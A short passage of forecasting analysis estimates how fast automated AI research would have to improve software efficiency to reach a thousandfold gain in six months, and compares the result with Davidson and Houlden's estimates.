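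For a thousandfold gain in six months, new chips could contribute a factor of about 1.6 at the present pace, and efficiency would have to supply the remaining factor of 620. That is nearly six years of efficiency gains at threefold a year, so AI researchers would have to make software progress about twelve times as fast as now for the whole six months. That pace is above Davidson and Houlden's median guess for the initial effect of full automation, but within their range.
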